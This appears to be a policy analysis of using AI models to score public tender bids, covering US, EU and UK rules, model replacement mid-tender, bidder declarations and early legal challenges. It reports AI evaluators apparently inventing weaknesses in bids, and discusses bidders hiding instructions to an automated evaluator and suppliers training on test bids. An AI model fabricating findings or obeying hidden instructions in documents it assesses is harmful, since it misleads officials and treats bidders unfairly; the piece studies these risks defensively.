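M-25-22 applies to AI contracts at most federal agencies if the tender was issued since about the end of September 2025. Its rules are firmer on some subjects than on others.

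| Subject | What M-25-22 asks for | How firmly | What a bid scorer needs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trials before award, then regular checks on the agency's own data | Required, though trials only as far as practicable | Manipulated bids among the test files |
| Logs | Documentation that lets the agency track performance | Encouraged | A full record of every score |
| Changes | Standards for new versions, a return to the old one if they fail, notice of new features | Encouraged or left for agencies to consider | A ban on changes during a tender |
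| Exit | Protection against lock-in, such as portable data and help for the next supplier | Required, but the form can vary | Access to old versions for auditors |

The most useful rule for preventing corruption is to deny the supplier access to the test data, because a supplier that has seen the test bids can train its model to do well on them. Contracts must also permanently bar suppliers from training commercially available models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Otherwise, a roofing firm's prices and methods could end up in a chatbot that its rivals use.

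M-25-22 does less to limit secrecy. A contract must set out how the supplier tests its system and can't stop the agency from sharing the results internally, but this doesn't give a losing bidder access to them. The town would need another clause that lets auditors, courts and a bidder's expert under a duty of confidentiality inspect the system. It should put that clause in the tender, since a supplier has little reason to agree to it after signing.

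The memorandum also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. An officer who summarises bids with her office software could therefore be evaluating them with a system that nobody bought or tested for that purpose. The town can close this gap by applying its rules to any AI that reads a bid, whatever product it came with. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, added contract terms for language models, but these concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

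The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) gives buyers text to attach to a contract. It is a working document for a network of public buyers, and Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes the clauses as non-binding. A lighter set for systems that are not high-risk covers risk assessment, continuing monitoring, technical documentation, logging and record-keeping, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. The town would probably use the lighter set because the AI Act's high-risk list does not include procurement, but it could choose the stricter one. Both sets cover only matters specific to AI, so the town still has to write terms on price, liability and most exit terms into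 the main contract.

The UK government's *PPN 017* (2025) replaced the 2024 note PPN 02/24 for procurements that began on or after 24 February 2025, updating the terminology without changing the policy. Most of the note concerns bidders who use AI to write their bids. It says that officials should use AI to support their decisions but not rely on it. It refers buyers of AI to older guidance and sets no terms for logs, model updates or contract exit.

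### If the developer replaces the model during a tender

Suppose the town's model has scored two of the three roof bids when the developer replaces it with a new version. Firm A has 34 points for quality and Firm B has 33. The new version gives Firm C 35, but it scores bids 3 points higher on average than the old one, which would probably have given Firm C about 32. Firm C now leads on quality because the town scored its bid after the replacement.

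M-25-22's suggested terms would not prevent this. A new version can meet every performance standard and still be unfair to Firm A, since a fair comparison needs the same scorer for every bid, even if a better one is available. The contract could say:

> From the publication of a tender until the deadline for challenging the award, the supplier shall keep the named version of the model, with its settings and filters, unchanged and available. If it must withdraw that version for security reasons, it shall tell the town at once and shall not substitute another. The town shall then stop scoring, inform all bidders and set aside every quality score. If the replacement named in the tender notice has passed the acceptance test, it shall score all the bids again. Otherwise, officers shall score them. The supplier shall keep the old version available to auditors and courts until the periods for challenge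 and prosecution have ended.

The clause covers settings and filters because a supplier can change them without changing the version number. It requires the supplier to stop the system rather than restore the previous version as M-25-22 suggests, because an attacker may already know how to exploit that version.

Naming the replacement in advance matters most for preventing corruption. If the town could see the results from both versions first, an official could keep whichever favoured her friend. If the results were independent, a firm with a one-in-three chance under each version would have a 56 percent chance of winning under at least one. Two versions of one model usually agree more often than independent results would, so the real advantage would be smaller, but there is no reason to allow it. The old scores stay on file so that an auditor can see how the change affected them.

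The town should run the acceptance test before the tender opens. It could decide how large a difference between the two versions it will tolerate, then run both on 100 old bids, some with planted instructions. If the developer replaces the model after scoring has finished, the award can stand, and the town needs the old version only for checks.

Bidders are not parties to the town's contract with its supplier, so the town also has to put the rules on rescoring in every tender notice. If the supplier is a reseller, it can promise only what its agreement with the developer allows.

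A large developer is unlikely to freeze a model for one small town. But many developers sell access to dated versions and announce when they will withdraw them, so the town can at least check that the withdrawal date falls after the end of the tender. The town could also use a model that it can download and keep. Nobody could then replace the model remotely, but the town would have to supply the protective software that a developer would otherwise run. A regional purchasing body would be better placed to supply that software and to negotiate with developers.

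### What bidders should have to submit and sign

PPN 017 suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether somebody checked the result. Officials should not score the answers. But a firm that falsely answers no is unlikely to get caught, and an officer who reads an honest yes may hold it against the firm anyway.

To guard against manipulated input, the town should control the files bidders submit and ask whether they contain concealed content, rather than whether the bidder used AI. A firm can hide white text in a bid without AI, and an honest firm can use a chatbot to tidy its grammar.

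Bidders could type their answers on quality into length-limited fields on the tender portal and upload drawings separately as images. The portal would reject files that contain scripts, attachments or invisible layers. Before submission, it would show bidders the exact text that the model will read. They could then remove an old watermark or a forgotten keyword list left in a template, and would struggle to claim they didn't know about any hidden instruction they left in.

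The bidder would then sign a declaration:

> Everything in this bid is visible to a person reading the displayed pages, and the bid contains no instruction to an automated evaluator. We have checked the parts that consultants, subcontractors and manufacturers supplied.

The declaration also makes a hidden command easier to punish, because a signed statement that the bid contains no such command is false if the bid does contain one. The command alone is not a false statement.

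A Polish case suggests that the consequences can be strict. Notes from Poland's *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI-generated bid* (2025) reports that the construction firm Exdrog used AI for 280 pages of explanations that cited nonexistent tax rulings. Poland's National Appeal Chamber ordered the roads authority to re-examine the bids without Exdrog's. The chamber found that Exdrog had misled the buyer, though it accepted that the firm had been careless and had not meant to deceive.

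The same distinction would suit hidden text. After giving the firm a chance to explain, the town could reject the bid even if the firm didn't know about the text, but ban the firm from later tenders only if it knew or had failed to check. EU law allows a ban of up to three years for attempts to influence a buyer improperly. A three-year ban would cost a firm that earns €20,000 a year from public contracts €60,000, compared with €2,000 for losing a 1 percent chance of the roof contract.

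A ban is a weak penalty for a firm set up last month. A deposit that the town keeps after a proven breach would be a stronger one, but it would also discourage small honest firms from bidding. The Italian evidence on discretion suggests that corruption does more harm when few firms compete, so the deposit should be small.

### Published criteria and bids written to please the model

EU law requires buyers to publish their criteria and normally the weight of each one. This lets rivals object to a rigged requirement, but it also lets every firm paste the criteria into a chatbot. Local Government Lawyer suggests that bidders might all feed the same tender documents into AI tools, and warns that AI could increase the number of bids without increasing the buyer's capacity to evaluate them.

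If the quality scores are then all within one point of each other, even a small price difference decides who wins the contract. Under the price formula above, a firm that bids 2 percent more than the lowest bidder loses about 1.2 points.

It makes more sense to publish criteria that are hard to satisfy with words alone than to keep the criteria secret, which would favour a firm with a friend in the procurement office. A town that gives 5 points for a promise to repair leaks within 48 hours can write the promise into the contract, with a €1,000 deduction for each late repair. Any chatbot can write the promise, but a firm that expects to make ten late repairs knows it would lose €10,000. Points for completed roofs that the town can visit work similarly. Criteria such as "demonstrates a strong understanding of our needs" mostly reward good prose and should carry few points.

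Some qualities are hard to put in a contract, such as how considerately the builders will work around a school in term time. The town could interview the site manager about these, but that would restore some of the discretion the model was supposed to remove.

### Challenges to AI evaluation

No tribunal in the United States appears to have overturned an award because an agency used AI to evaluate bids. The first challenges show that an agency's use of AI is hard to prove.

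In GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), a firm that had lost an order for cloud services alleged that AI, not officials, had evaluated the bids. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had evaluated them. Salient did not answer that point in its later comments, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and did not rule on whether the agency could have used AI in that way.

TRAX's complaint had more factual support. The Army had marked TRAX down for planning to reorganise staff by mirroring the missile range's structure. TRAX pointed out that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and the Army conceded the mistake. In a May 2026 decision that does not mention AI, GAO held that the mistake had done no harm because the official who chose the winner had not relied on it.

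In July, TRAX took the case to the US Court of Federal Claims and called the mistake a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody had checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). TRAX also says the Army's records don't show whether a person or an AI tool identified the winner's strengths. TRAX's offer was $29.4 million cheaper. The Army declined to comment, and the case appears to be pending.

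An invented weakness does not prove that AI was involved. LexBlog describes another case, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency marked down a bidder for discussing obsolete networks that the bidder had never mentioned. GAO upheld that complaint in January 2026 because the record did not support the evaluation. It did not uphold TRAX's complaint because the winning bid's other strengths were enough to justify the agency's judgement.

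GAO's test for harmless errors may suit human evaluators better than AI. The Army's comparison of the two bids on management and continuity rested on 15 strengths and weaknesses. If an officer misread one page, the other 14 findings may still be sound. But if a model wrote all 15 and invented one, there is good reason to check the rest before calling the error harmless. A tribunal can make this distinction only if the record shows who or what wrote each finding. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first challenge to succeed will probably do so because an agency failed to document its decision.

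Bidders also have to know that AI was used in an evaluation before they can challenge its use. Some US tenders now disclose the use of AI and state that the government "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool", as quoted in Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*. The article raises the question of how a losing firm could tell whether a person or a chatbot had rejected it. In an op-ed for Washington Technology, David Timm, a partner at the same law firm, raised the concern that few civilian agencies report AI bid evaluation as "high-impact", the label that triggers extra safeguards. Under the government's definition, that label depends on whether the AI's output is the main basis for a decision, so an agency can avoid it by describing the model as an assistant.

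The town could require every finding to quote the passage in the bid it relies on. Ordinary software can check that the quotation appears in the bid, which would have caught the obsolete networks. This check might not have caught the mistake about TRAX, because the word "mirroring" did appear in the proposal. An officer therefore also has to check what the passage means.

With a right to human re-evaluation, a losing firm would not have to prove how the model went wrong. During the pause before the contract is signed, the firm could ask an officer to score its bid and the winner's without first seeing the model's scores. The officer would need to score both because the model may have overrated the winner. If her ranking differed from the model's, a second officer would score the same two bids, and the town would publish the reasons for the final result.

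Nearly every losing firm would use this right if it were free. The town could limit it to firms within, say, 10 points of the winner, or charge a small fee and refund it if the ranking changes. A losing firm could also bribe the officers who handle its request. To make this harder, the town should draw the officers by lot after the request arrives, from a pool that includes officers from neighbouring towns, and keep their names from the bidders until they have finished.
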